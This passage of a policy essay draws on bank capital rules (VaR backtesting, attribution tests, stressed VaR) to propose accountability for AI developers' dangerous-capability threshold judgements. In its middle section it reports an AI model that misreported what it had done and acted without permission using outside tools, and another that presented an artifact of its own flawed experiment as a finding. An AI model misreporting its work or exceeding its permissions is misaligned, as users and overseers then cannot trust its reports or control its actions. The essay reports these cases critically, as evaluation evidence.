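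| Lack of precision | The risk model leaves out a price difference that matters | Raise the multiplier if the bank is more prone to this than others | The tasks omit a step that matters in a real attack |
| Bad luck or a market shift | The random 1% of days, or a jump in volatility | Often no increase | The 10% chance in a forecast made with 90% probability, or a new technique that nobody foresaw |
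| Trading during the day | A large losing trade after the bank calculated VaR | Consider an increase, even though the risk model may be sound | An update after the judgement makes the AI model more capable |

The committee also considered a loss far above VaR more worrying than one just above it, although the multiplier depends only on the number of misses.

It was lenient about market shifts because any method that relies on past prices will miss some of them. Developers would have a weaker claim to the same leniency. Markets are calm in most years, but people find better ways to use AI models all the time, as the jump from 5% to 71% in GPT-4 Turbo's results showed. A developer can't foresee the particular technique, but it can expect one and allow for it in the forecast. Otherwise, it could attribute nearly every miss to an unexpected shift.

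### How supervisors relaxed the rule in 2020

In March 2020 COVID-19 caused almost every market to move violently, and banks had far more exceptions than usual. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 exceptions at nine of the most important US banks in the first quarter, an average of 6.3 per bank. If the risk models had been accurate and each day independent of the others, each bank would have been expected to have about 0.6.

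Supervisors worried about procyclicality, a rule's tendency to worsen a crisis by tightening at the wrong moment. Banks that had just lost money would have needed more capital, and might have met the requirement by lending less and trading less with customers. US regulators therefore let banks keep their end-of-2019 multiplier until 30 September 2020. According to Abboud and colleagues, this lowered banks' market-risk capital requirements by $3.3 billion, or 9%. The OCC's *Market Risk* (2020), a bulletin from the supervisor of US national banks, describes the same relief as an option for certain banks.

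Regulators then collected data on the causes and excluded only the exceptions from 6 to 27 March, when volatility was extreme across markets. They kept those outside that window, which mostly came from month-end revaluations or from risks particular to one bank.

Abboud and colleagues tested whether better risk models would have performed well in the quarter. They worked at the Federal Reserve Board, so they were assessing their own institution's decision. They applied several standard methods to a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best, a GARCH method that adjusts quickly to changes in volatility, still had six exceptions. Two versions of historical simulation had nine each, and a GARCH method with old settings and week-old data had 11. The banks had done about as well as the best of these methods, with far more complicated portfolios.

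This is good evidence that the banks' risk models were no worse than the alternatives, but not that the banks had enough capital. The 1996 calculation estimates how much larger VaR should have been, regardless of whose fault the shortfall was. The higher multiplier may therefore still have been needed in March 2020 to correct for VaR being too low, even though it would have been unfair as a fine. The relief is easier to defend because VaR itself had risen with volatility, which raised capital requirements without any change in the multiplier, and because the largest banks' gains on new trades more than covered the losses on positions they already held.

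Other supervisors chose different methods. In Britain, the PRA's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks offset the higher multiplier by holding less capital for risks that VaR leaves out. The PRA ended this arrangement on 30 September. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, granted a temporary exemption. The European Central Bank sets a second, "qualitative" multiplier to compensate for possible underestimates of risk. In April the ECB (2020) temporarily reduced this multiplier to offset the increase that exceptions were causing.

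The trade press article *Rewards for failure* objected that euro-area banks with better risk models were the least able to benefit. This was probably because those banks had little or no qualitative increase for supervisors to cut. If exceptions add 0.5 to a bank's multiplier, supervisors can offset that completely by removing an existing 0.5 qualitative increase for weak risk management, but a bank without one has its multiplier rise by the full 0.5. A later EU amendment avoided this by letting supervisors exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 case by case, but only if deficiencies in the risk model had not caused them (Better Regulation, *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend*, 2020).

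In a 2020 Bloomberg Opinion column, *Investment Banks Get a Coronavirus Trading Pass*, Elisa Martinuzzi opposed the relief altogether. She accused regulators of choosing to "ignore an alarm bell" and compared the relief to letting a credit card customer off for late payments. She pointed out that Wall Street banks had just had their best quarter for trading revenue in eight years. That revenue suggests the banks could have afforded the capital.

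AI developers would ask for similar relief if a new technique turned many past judgements into misses. A regulator could then apply the American test and check whether independent evaluators using standard methods had made the same mistakes. If they had, singling out one developer would be unfair, but everyone would have underestimated what AI models can do, which is a reason for stronger safeguards everywhere. The banks' best argument, that the penalty itself would deepen the crisis, has only a partial counterpart in AI. For example, restricting AI models during a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks might also hinder the people defending against the attacks.

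### What could play the part of capital

Capital absorbs a bank's losses after they happen, but nothing an AI developer does before release absorbs the harm from a catastrophe. If a model helps someone spread a disease, stronger safeguards on the next model won't help the victims. A developer could set aside money or buy insurance, which would be capital in the literal sense, but money cannot undo deaths, and the harms in question could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could pay.

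The available substitutes all make harm less likely or limit how far it spreads:

- A wider safety margin means that the developer applies the stronger safeguards to AI models that score some way below the threshold.
- Stronger default safeguards apply to every new AI model, whatever its evaluation shows, and so do not depend on a forecast that has proved unreliable.
- Longer outside testing gives independent evaluators more weeks with the AI model before release, and may also find the next miss early.
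- Slower release starts with a small group of vetted users, so a wrong judgement exposes fewer people at first.

Mehta proposes similar controls, including network isolation, tool restrictions, limits on deployment speed and more frequent audits. Mehta would set the basic level of control from measurements over a recent period, and tighten it at once if an AI model crossed a threshold fixed in advance. Using both rules would also suit a record of misses, because a count over 20 judgements changes slowly and a single serious miss may need a response the same day.

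A developer in the red zone could also lose the right to make its own threshold judgements, as a bank can lose permission to use its own risk model. An outside evaluator would then make the judgements, or a default rule would treat all the developer's most capable AI models as above the threshold until its record improved.

### A margin that widens with misses

Of the four substitutes, the safety margin is the easiest to tie to past error because it has a size. As with the bank multiplier, one can ask how much wider the margin would have needed to be for the forecasts to come true as often as the developer claimed.

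Suppose a developer tests AI models on 100 hacking tasks, and a model that can solve 60 has reached the threshold. Elicitation may understate what a model can do, so the developer declares a model below the threshold only if it solves fewer than 50. This margin of ten tasks depends on a forecast that, with 95% probability, a better-funded outside test of the frozen copy will find no more than ten further tasks that the model can solve. The register records the judgement as this forecast, so the judgement counts as a miss if the outside test finds more than ten, even if the total is still below 60.

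If the errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, 95% coverage requires a margin of 1.645 standard deviations. A developer with three misses in 20 has 85% coverage, which corresponds to a margin of 1.036 standard deviations. The margin should therefore grow by a factor of 1.59 (1.645/1.036), from 10 tasks to 16.

| Misses in 20 | Coverage achieved | Factor | Margin | AI model must solve fewer than | Cautious margin |
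|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 90% or more | 1.00 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 85% | 1.59 | 16 | 44 | 12 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.95 | 20 | 40 | 13 |
| 5 | 75% | 2.44 | 24 | 36 | 14 |
| 6 | 70% | 3.14 | 31 | 29 | 15 |

The developer's margin rises in much larger steps than a bank's capital requirement. A bank's fifth exception adds 13% to its requirement, while the developer's third miss adds 59% to its margin, because each miss is a twentieth of the developer's record. An accurate developer would have at least three misses through bad luck 7.5% of the time.

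The last column shows a gentler rule, which adds the developer's results to an imaginary record of 40 judgements with two misses, the rate the developer claims. Three misses in 20 become five in 60, and the margin grows only to 12. But a developer that really is wrong 20% of the time needs a margin of 20 and would typically get 13. Someone has to choose the size of the imaginary record, and a larger one gives the developer more benefit of the doubt.

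The registrar could learn more from the same 20 judgements by using the size of each error. A margin of ten tasks assumes that the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of about six. The average probably isn't zero, since later tests usually find more ability and rarely less. If outside tests find five more tasks on average, with the same spread around that average, the margin should be 15, however many misses there were.

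A wider margin has no effect on AI models that are far from the threshold, including those the developer already treats as dangerous. Banks differ in this respect because every bank with a trading book has a VaR to multiply. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, its highest cyber level, so that model has no higher threshold to stay below. Anthropic's policy has no decisive test score from which to measure a margin. In such cases the penalty would have to be longer external testing or a slower release, and the number of weeks added could rise with the number of misses.

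### Who can impose the consequences

The bank multiplier has the force of law. The 2014 edition of the Federal Reserve's market-risk rule contains the full schedule of multipliers, from 3.00 to 4.00. A US bank counts its exceptions each quarter and applies the corresponding multiplier itself, even if no one has accused it of wrongdoing. The Federal Reserve can notify a bank in writing that a different adjustment is appropriate. The OCC also keeps its general power to act against banks with deficient capital or unsafe practices.

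The European Commission's powers over AI developers are newer. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. That is large enough to matter, but under the AI Act the fine is for breaching duties such as evaluating models, testing them against attack and reporting serious incidents. A developer could fulfil these duties conscientiously and still reach the wrong conclusion about a threshold, and the Act has no schedule of penalties for that. Mehta adds that tools a developer builds purely for its own use remain largely outside the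 Act, although they may include its most capable models.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's approach as licensing in practice. The withdrawal shows that a government can take an AI model off the market within days, but it is closer to forbidding a bank's risk model than to raising the bank's capital multiplier. A regulator with only that power may hesitate to use it after three misses in 20.

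Developers can also restrict themselves. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it went further and abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October and that it was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead without the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed to the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray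 (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

OpenAI gave up a finished product because of its own tests, which is more severe than any step in the bank schedule. But those tests measured how the model behaved, not whether it had crossed a capability threshold, and OpenAI wasn't responding to an earlier judgement that had proved wrong. The decision also depended on the company's leadership, which could decide differently next time if a competitor were about to release something similar. OpenAI says it will argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In the meantime, a developer could publish its own schedule of consequences before any misses occur and have an outside registrar count them, so that everyone could see if the developer ignored the schedule.

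## Checking that evaluation scores track real-world ability

A higher multiplier applies only after a risk model has failed, but supervisors can find some faults earlier. A risk model is a simplified copy of the systems a bank uses to price its trades, and the bank can compare the two every day. AI evaluations are also simplified copies, in their case of real-world tasks. A developer that tests an AI model for an afternoon, instead of watching an attacker use it for months, assumes that models that do badly on the test would also do badly at the real task.

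### Two calculations of one day's profit

A trading desk's pricing systems value every contract in detail because the desk has to know what to charge. The risk model has to value the same contracts under many hypothetical market movements, so it uses approximations. For example, it might apply one average credit spread to 300 different corporate bonds.

The Basel Committee uses the profit-and-loss attribution test to measure how much these shortcuts matter. For each desk, the bank calculates the day's hypothetical profit or loss with its full pricing systems. It then calculates a "risk-theoretical" profit or loss for the same positions with the risk model's own valuation method, using only the risk factors in that model. Both calculations use the day's actual market movements, so comparing them shows whether the risk model converts a given market movement into roughly the right profit or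 loss, but not whether VaR allowed for enough volatility.

Here is an invented week at one desk, with each column ranked from the worst day to the best.

| Day | Full pricing systems | Rank | Risk model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −$1.9m | 1 | −$1.1m | 1 |
| Tuesday | −$0.4m | 2 | $0.1m | 3 |
| Wednesday | $0.3m | 3 | −$0.2m | 2 |
| Thursday | $0.8m | 4 | $0.6m | 4 |
| Friday | $1.5m | 5 | $0.9m | 5 |

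The Spearman rank correlation measures whether the two methods put the days in the same order. It is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks:

ρ = covariance of the ranks / (standard deviation of one set × standard deviation of the other)

When no ranks are tied, this simplifies to 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a day's two ranks and n is the number of days. The methods' ranks differ by one on Tuesday and on Wednesday, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. The correlation is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

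The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance ignores which day was which and compares the overall spread of results. For any amount x, let F(x) be the share of days with a result of x or lower. The distance is the largest gap between the two methods' shares:

D = max |F(x) for the risk model − F(x) for the full systems|

The full systems show a result at or below −$1.9 million on one day in five and the risk model on none, so the gap between the two fractions is 0.2. No other amount gives a larger gap, so D is 0.2. This means little with only five days, because each day counts for 0.2. The real test uses the latest 250 trading days, so each day counts for 0.004.

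| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 |
| Amber | Anything between green and red | |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 |

A desk needs both metrics because each can miss errors that the other detects. If a risk model reproduced exactly half of every profit and loss, it would rank the days perfectly, so the correlation would be 1. But with normally distributed results, the distance would be about 0.16, which is in the red zone. A risk model that produced the right spread of results on the wrong days would have a tiny distance but a correlation near 0.

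The attribution test's limits are fairly generous. A risk model that reproduced only 70% of every profit and loss would have a distance of about 0.085 and could stay in the green zone, although its VaR would be 30% too low. But the desk should then expect about 13 exceptions a year, above the limit of 12, so the backtest would probably catch the error.

A desk in the red zone loses the right to use its risk model for capital and must use the regulators' standard formula. To regain the right, it must return to green and satisfy the limits on exceptions over the previous 12 months. An amber desk keeps its risk model but incurs a capital surcharge. The whole bank loses the right if its qualifying desks account for less than 10% of its market-risk capital requirement.

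The committee also limits how far a bank may adjust the data before comparing the figures. If the pricing systems and the risk model take prices from different suppliers or at different times of day, the bank may use the pricing systems' data in the risk model's calculation, provided that it documents the change and shows the effect. It may not use the risk model's data in the pricing systems' calculation, so it can't improve the match by making the pricing systems' figure, the more realistic of the two, less realistic.

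### An attribution test for evaluations

The AI version of backtesting would compare models' scores on a cheap evaluation with their results in a more expensive and more realistic test. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the range of tests available. It starts with comparisons of benchmark scores, in which a developer checks a new model against an older one it has already judged safe. "Bottleneck" assessments test for a particular skill that experts think novices lack, such as carrying out laboratory work. In threat simulations, people attempt long stretches of a harmless version of an attack, with and without the AI model. The Forum suggests that developers may also run uplift studies to check whether the supposed bottlenecks are real.

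An attribution test would add a pass mark and a consequence for failing it. Developers would rank their AI models by evaluation score and by result on a realistic test, and a registrar would publish the correlation between the two rankings. If the correlation for an evaluation fell in the red zone, developers could no longer use that evaluation to support a judgement that an AI model is below a threshold. They would have to run the realistic test on the model or apply the stronger safeguards by default.

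The evaluation and the realistic test would need the same set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's system, according to EconoTimes (2026). If a developer used the standard software for its evaluation and the adapter for the realistic test, the difference in scores could look like a fault in the evaluation's tasks. The committee's one-way rule would also work here. Developers could adjust the evaluation to match the realistic test, but not the other way round.

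The rank correlation is easy to apply to AI evaluations because it doesn't depend on the units of the scores. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance needs a common unit, which benchmark scores and uplift measurements don't share. But the rank correlation alone can miss serious errors. Suppose a developer uses an evaluation to predict uplifts of 2, 4, 6 and 8 percentage points for four AI models, and trials find 6, 12, 18 and 24. The predicted ranking is perfect, but if the threshold is 10 points, the developer would have wrongly placed three of the four models below it. Developers should therefore state what uplift a score implies, so that a registrar can also check the average size of the error.

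Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found a similar gap between ranking models and measuring their level of ability in three benchmarks of paid digital work. They expect models that improve on the benchmarks to become more useful in practice. But a high score would not show that a model could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

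### Eight AI models instead of 250 days

A bank gets 250 pairs of figures a year from each desk. A developer gets one pair per AI model, and only if someone pays for the realistic test. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate margin of error for a correlation r from n pairs:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.80, z is 1.10. With 250 pairs, the standard error is 0.064, and converting the ends of the 95% interval back into correlations gives 0.75 to 0.84. With eight pairs, the standard error is 0.45 and the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96, so the evaluation could be anything from nearly worthless to excellent.

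The zones would then depend heavily on luck. With eight AI models, an evaluation whose true correlation with the realistic test is only 0.5 has about an 11% chance of showing 0.80 or more, while an evaluation with a true correlation of 0.9 has about a 9% chance of falling in the red zone. A registrar who observed 0.80 would need about 75 AI models to rule out a true correlation below 0.70. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is unusable with eight AI models, even if the scores share a common unit, because each model counts for 0.125 and the red zone starts at 0.12.

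Adding older AI models increases the sample size but can make the evaluation look more accurate than it is. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so nearly any two tests will rank models from a span of several years in a similar order. The threshold judgement usually concerns the latest models, which are much closer in ability. Suppose the correlation is 0.90 across all models and the latest models' scores are spread only a quarter as widely. If the evaluation's errors stay the same size, the correlation among the latest models is only about 0.46.

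Splitting the realistic test into separate tasks is a better way to get more data. If eight AI models each attempt 30 realistic tasks, and the developer has predicted each result, there are 240 pairs of predictions and results. These pairs are not independent, because misjudging a model affects all 30 predictions about it. If the errors for the same model have a correlation of 0.1, the 240 pairs provide about as much information as 62 independent ones, far more than the eight pairs from a single overall result per model.

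### What the laboratory and software trials found

Few realistic tests involve enough people for their results to be usefully correlated with evaluation scores. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine published comparisons of people doing harmful tasks, or stand-ins for them, with and without AI. One had 24 participants in groups of eight, another had 30 in groups of ten, and a third had 15 teams. The largest sample listed was 100 people in four groups of 25, and several entries gave no sample size.

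Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. The nine listed ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5. Two were statistically significant, four were not, and significance was not reported for the other three. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, but its report on the next generation gave a ratio of 1.5 for the same model on a similar task. If results from realistic trials vary that much, even a perfect evaluation could not match them.

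*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in 2026, describes a larger trial. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled a long and difficult procedure. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to AI models and the rest only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest difference being 68.8% to 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

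This was strong evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. A trial of this size would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase in completion of the core sequence, but it had less than a 30% chance of detecting a doubling. The difference of −1.4 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +6. A developer that had forecast a gap of less than 10 points, as in the earlier register entry, would have been right. The researchers contrasted the result with AI models' strong scores on biology benchmarks, which would have led people to expect more help than the novices got. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and their successors are much more capable, so a developer can't cite it to clear an AI model released today.

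METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found a similar gap in software in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Benchmarks had suggested that AI was already good at programming, and the developers expected it to cut their time by 24%. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Even afterwards, the developers thought that AI had cut their time by 20%.

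In a follow-up that began later in 2025, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these results unreliable and decided to redesign the experiment, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halved the time for half of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, it would save 25% on average. But if developers withheld half of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial would show a saving of only 17%.

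A dangerous-capability trial could run into the same problem. As people come to depend on AI, it gets harder to recruit a comparison group that will work without it, and harder to be sure that its members aren't using it. The realistic test then understates uplift just as uplift becomes large. In banking, by contrast, wide use of a risk model doesn't make the bank's full pricing systems less accurate.

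### Two AI models with the same index score

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives AI models tasks from its staff's own work and grades the results by hand. Together, the two measures come close to an attribution test.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the October round covered six AI models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led, with work that met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had put the same two models at 166 and 164 on the index, so the two were close on both measures.

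In November the index and the test of real work disagreed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of both AI models. These successors were roughly level at the top of the index, but in the test GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

| AI model | Benchmark index | Graded work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
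| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

The index score for Fable 5.2 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If Epoch graded both rounds alike, OpenAI's model improved considerably on benchmarks between rounds but got no better at Epoch's work. The rank correlation across the four observations is about 0.54, well into the red zone. With so few observations, however, the 95% interval runs from −0.87 to 0.99, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

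The 17-point gap is uncertain. If the difference between the two AI models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 9 points, and a gap of 17 would be on the edge of statistical significance. The other AI model also did better on another demanding test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including cybersecurity and biology, although the model did badly at software engineering. The same evaluation could therefore pass or fail depending on which realistic test the developer chose, so the register should also name that test in advance.

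A percentage from hand grading also needs careful interpretation. Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failed task because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The requirements that were met may also be the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the AI models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it reported the blanks as a finding about those models. A grader could have given it credit for a tidy experiment even though the main finding was wrong. Similarly, an AI model that gets two-thirds of the steps right would not be enough for an attacker who needs every step to work.

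### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials of people can take months, and developers release new AI models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict the uplift from a new AI model:

U ≈ β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + … + βₙ × benchmark n

U is the uplift ratio, and each β is a weight estimated from AI models that already have both benchmark scores and trial results. A developer would put a new version's scores into the formula and run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift exceeded a limit fixed in advance. Biology and cybersecurity would each have their own benchmarks.

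This resembles how a bank uses a quick approximation for most purposes and regularly compares it with the full calculation. The proposal would also give researchers a reason to build benchmarks that predict harm rather than only rank AI models.

There is far too little data to fit such a formula at present. The nine ratios in the list come from several different tasks, and some concern the same AI model. If researchers fitted five irrelevant benchmarks and a constant to nine ratios, the formula would on average appear to explain 62.5% of the variation by chance alone. Vaccaro and colleagues partly guard against this by suggesting that a stand-in task should explain at least 25% of the variation in results not used to fit the formula.

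Their other standard is much weaker. They recommend accepting a harmless task as a proxy for a dangerous one only if the correlation between uplift on the two is at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 explains about 6% of the variation, and knowing the proxy result would narrow the range of likely values for the dangerous task by only 3%. A correlation of 0.80, the Basel minimum for the green zone, would narrow it by 40%. Researchers would need about 62 pairs of tasks even to show that an observed correlation of 0.25 differs from zero.

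Researchers can't ethically measure uplift on the dangerous task, so they need a proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues would test whether the proxy predicts results on similar but safe tasks, then use a similarity formula to judge how far the finding extends. In their worked example, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 to the dangerous task has an 88% chance of being valid. The formula's weights are only illustrative, however, and with them even a proxy with no similarity would have a 68% chance. Developers could not rely on the result until those weights were replaced with ones based on experiments.

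If developers ran spot-check trials only when the formula predicted high uplift, they would find its false alarms but never the dangerous AI models it had rated safe. The registrar should therefore also choose some AI models with low predicted uplift at random for trials. If each had a one-in-four chance of being chosen, a developer that wrongly cleared four AI models would have a 68% chance of facing a trial on at least one of them.

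Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend larger trials, with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety. They give a fivefold increase as an example, and the 2026 laboratory trial was large enough to detect one with that probability. But a smaller increase could matter when the harm could kill thousands of people. A trial designed to detect a doubling would need several hundred novices in each group if as few completed the procedure as in the 2026 trial.

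### When a test no longer separates AI models

Every evaluation eventually stops being informative if AI models keep improving. Suppose one AI model solves 97 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 99. The difference is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be luck. On harder tasks, the same improvement in ability might raise the score from 50 to 75, if the chance of success follows the usual S-shaped curve. The easier test is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish AI models that differ in ability.

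Saturation also ruins an attribution test. Once every score lies between 97 and 99, the ranking is mostly noise, and the correlation with any realistic result will fall towards zero. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends benchmarks with low saturation for comparing AI models, and says that developers usually write harder versions or find new tasks when old benchmarks stop being useful.

Anthropic has had this problem with its evaluations of automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of the autonomy evaluations in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report were saturated. The company based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. One of the 16 had never directly answered the question. Such surveys are a doubtful substitute for a test, since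 the developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their own speed by 39 percentage points. If Anthropic's researchers also overestimate AI, a "not yet" from them is somewhat more believable, but nobody has shown that they do.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the AI model had automated any important field. It also advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer more fine-grained answer options, and publish other evidence that would give earlier warning.

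By August the problem had grown. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic assessed an unreleased AI model called Model 2 and said it was less confident than before. Anthropic's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is a bigger problem for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold than for ranking models. A low score on a good proxy is evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a score near the maximum leaves the question open, because the real task may be far harder than the test.

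*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), describes Anthropic's harder test, CoBench. It measures how often an AI model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably handle. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

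CoBench clearly separates Model 2 from the others, whereas Anthropic's general capability index put it only 1.5 points ahead, which Zvi estimates is about a month's progress. But no AI model has yet replaced the research staff, so nobody can check whether one that did would score at the 85% mark rather than at 70% or 99%. A test of diagnosing past problems also leaves out much of a researcher's job, such as deciding which problem to work on.

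A more expensive test suggests how much this could matter. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI models to discover a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. So far the test covers only one discovery, which models might find unusually hard, but it requires a whole research project and leaves plenty of room for scores to rise.

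Replacing a saturated test breaks the record needed for validation. A score of 62.8% on CoBench can't be compared with a score on its predecessor, so the old pairs of evaluation scores and realistic results can't be used to validate the new test. Removing even one task can change the average. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. If they had kept it as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had received full marks, the model's average would have been 68% instead of 65%. Developers could preserve some continuity by running both the old and new tests on several AI models before the old one saturates.

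The Basel rule that counts a missing figure as an exception could be adapted for saturated tests. A developer whose evaluation no longer distinguishes between AI models is also missing a measurement, so the registrar could treat the developer as having failed the attribution test. The developer would then need a harder test or a realistic trial before it could declare an AI model below the threshold.

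## Testing under stressed conditions

A risk model can pass its backtest and its attribution test for years and then fail badly when markets change, because both tests use data from the past 12 months. An AI evaluation has the same weakness if the developer validates it only with this year's tools. After the crisis of 2007 to 2009, bank regulators began requiring a second forecast, which estimates how much today's portfolio would lose if very bad market conditions returned.

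### How calm years lowered VaR

Risk models estimate future volatility from past prices, and the Basel rules required at least one year of data. In early 2007, the previous year had been calm in most markets. Suppose the bank with $100 million of shares uses one year of data in which daily returns had a standard deviation of 1%, so its VaR is $2.33 million. If the standard deviation then jumps to 2.5%, an accurate VaR would be $5.82 million. The bank's figure now equals 0.93 standard deviations, so losses exceed it on about 18% of days instead of 1%.

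The risk model adjusts slowly. After three months, only a quarter of its data comes from the new conditions, and VaR has risen to $3.54 million, about 60% of what it should be. The backtest would probably have revealed the problem by then. But exceptions can raise the capital requirement by at most a third, and this bank needed two and a half times as much capital.

The Basel Committee acknowledged in *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011) that most banks' trading losses in the crisis were significantly higher than the minimum capital for market risk. One reason was that VaR relied on data from calm periods. Another was that it left out some risks, such as defaults and downgrades on certain credit products, so the committee added separate charges for those.

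### Adding a bad year to the formula

The response, known as Basel 2.5, dates from July 2009. Banks had long run stress tests, but the results did not enter the capital formula. Under Basel 2.5 a bank calculates VaR twice for the same current portfolio. Ordinary VaR uses recent data. Stressed VaR uses data from one unbroken 12-month stretch of severe market stress, which the Basel Committee says must be relevant to the positions the bank holds. The supervisor has to approve the choice of period. The capital requirement is the sum of two parts:

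capital = max(latest VaR, m × average VaR) + max(latest stressed VaR, s × average stressed VaR)

The averages cover the past 60 business days, and the multipliers m and s are each at least 3. If the bank's positions and VaR have been steady, the averages equal the latest figures. In this invented example, the standard deviation in the stressed year is 2.5%.

| | Ordinary | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
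| Daily standard deviation | 1% | 2.5% |
| One-day 99% VaR | $2.33m | $5.82m |
| Ten-day 99% VaR | $7.4m | $18.4m |
| Capital, with a multiplier of 3 | $22.1m | $55.2m |

The bank now needs $77.2 million, three and a half times as much as before.

The committee suggested 2007/2008 as the stressed period for many portfolios, but not for all. A bank that had bet against mortgage bonds would have made money in 2008, so data from that year would make its portfolio look safe. The bank has to find a year that would have hurt the positions it holds today.

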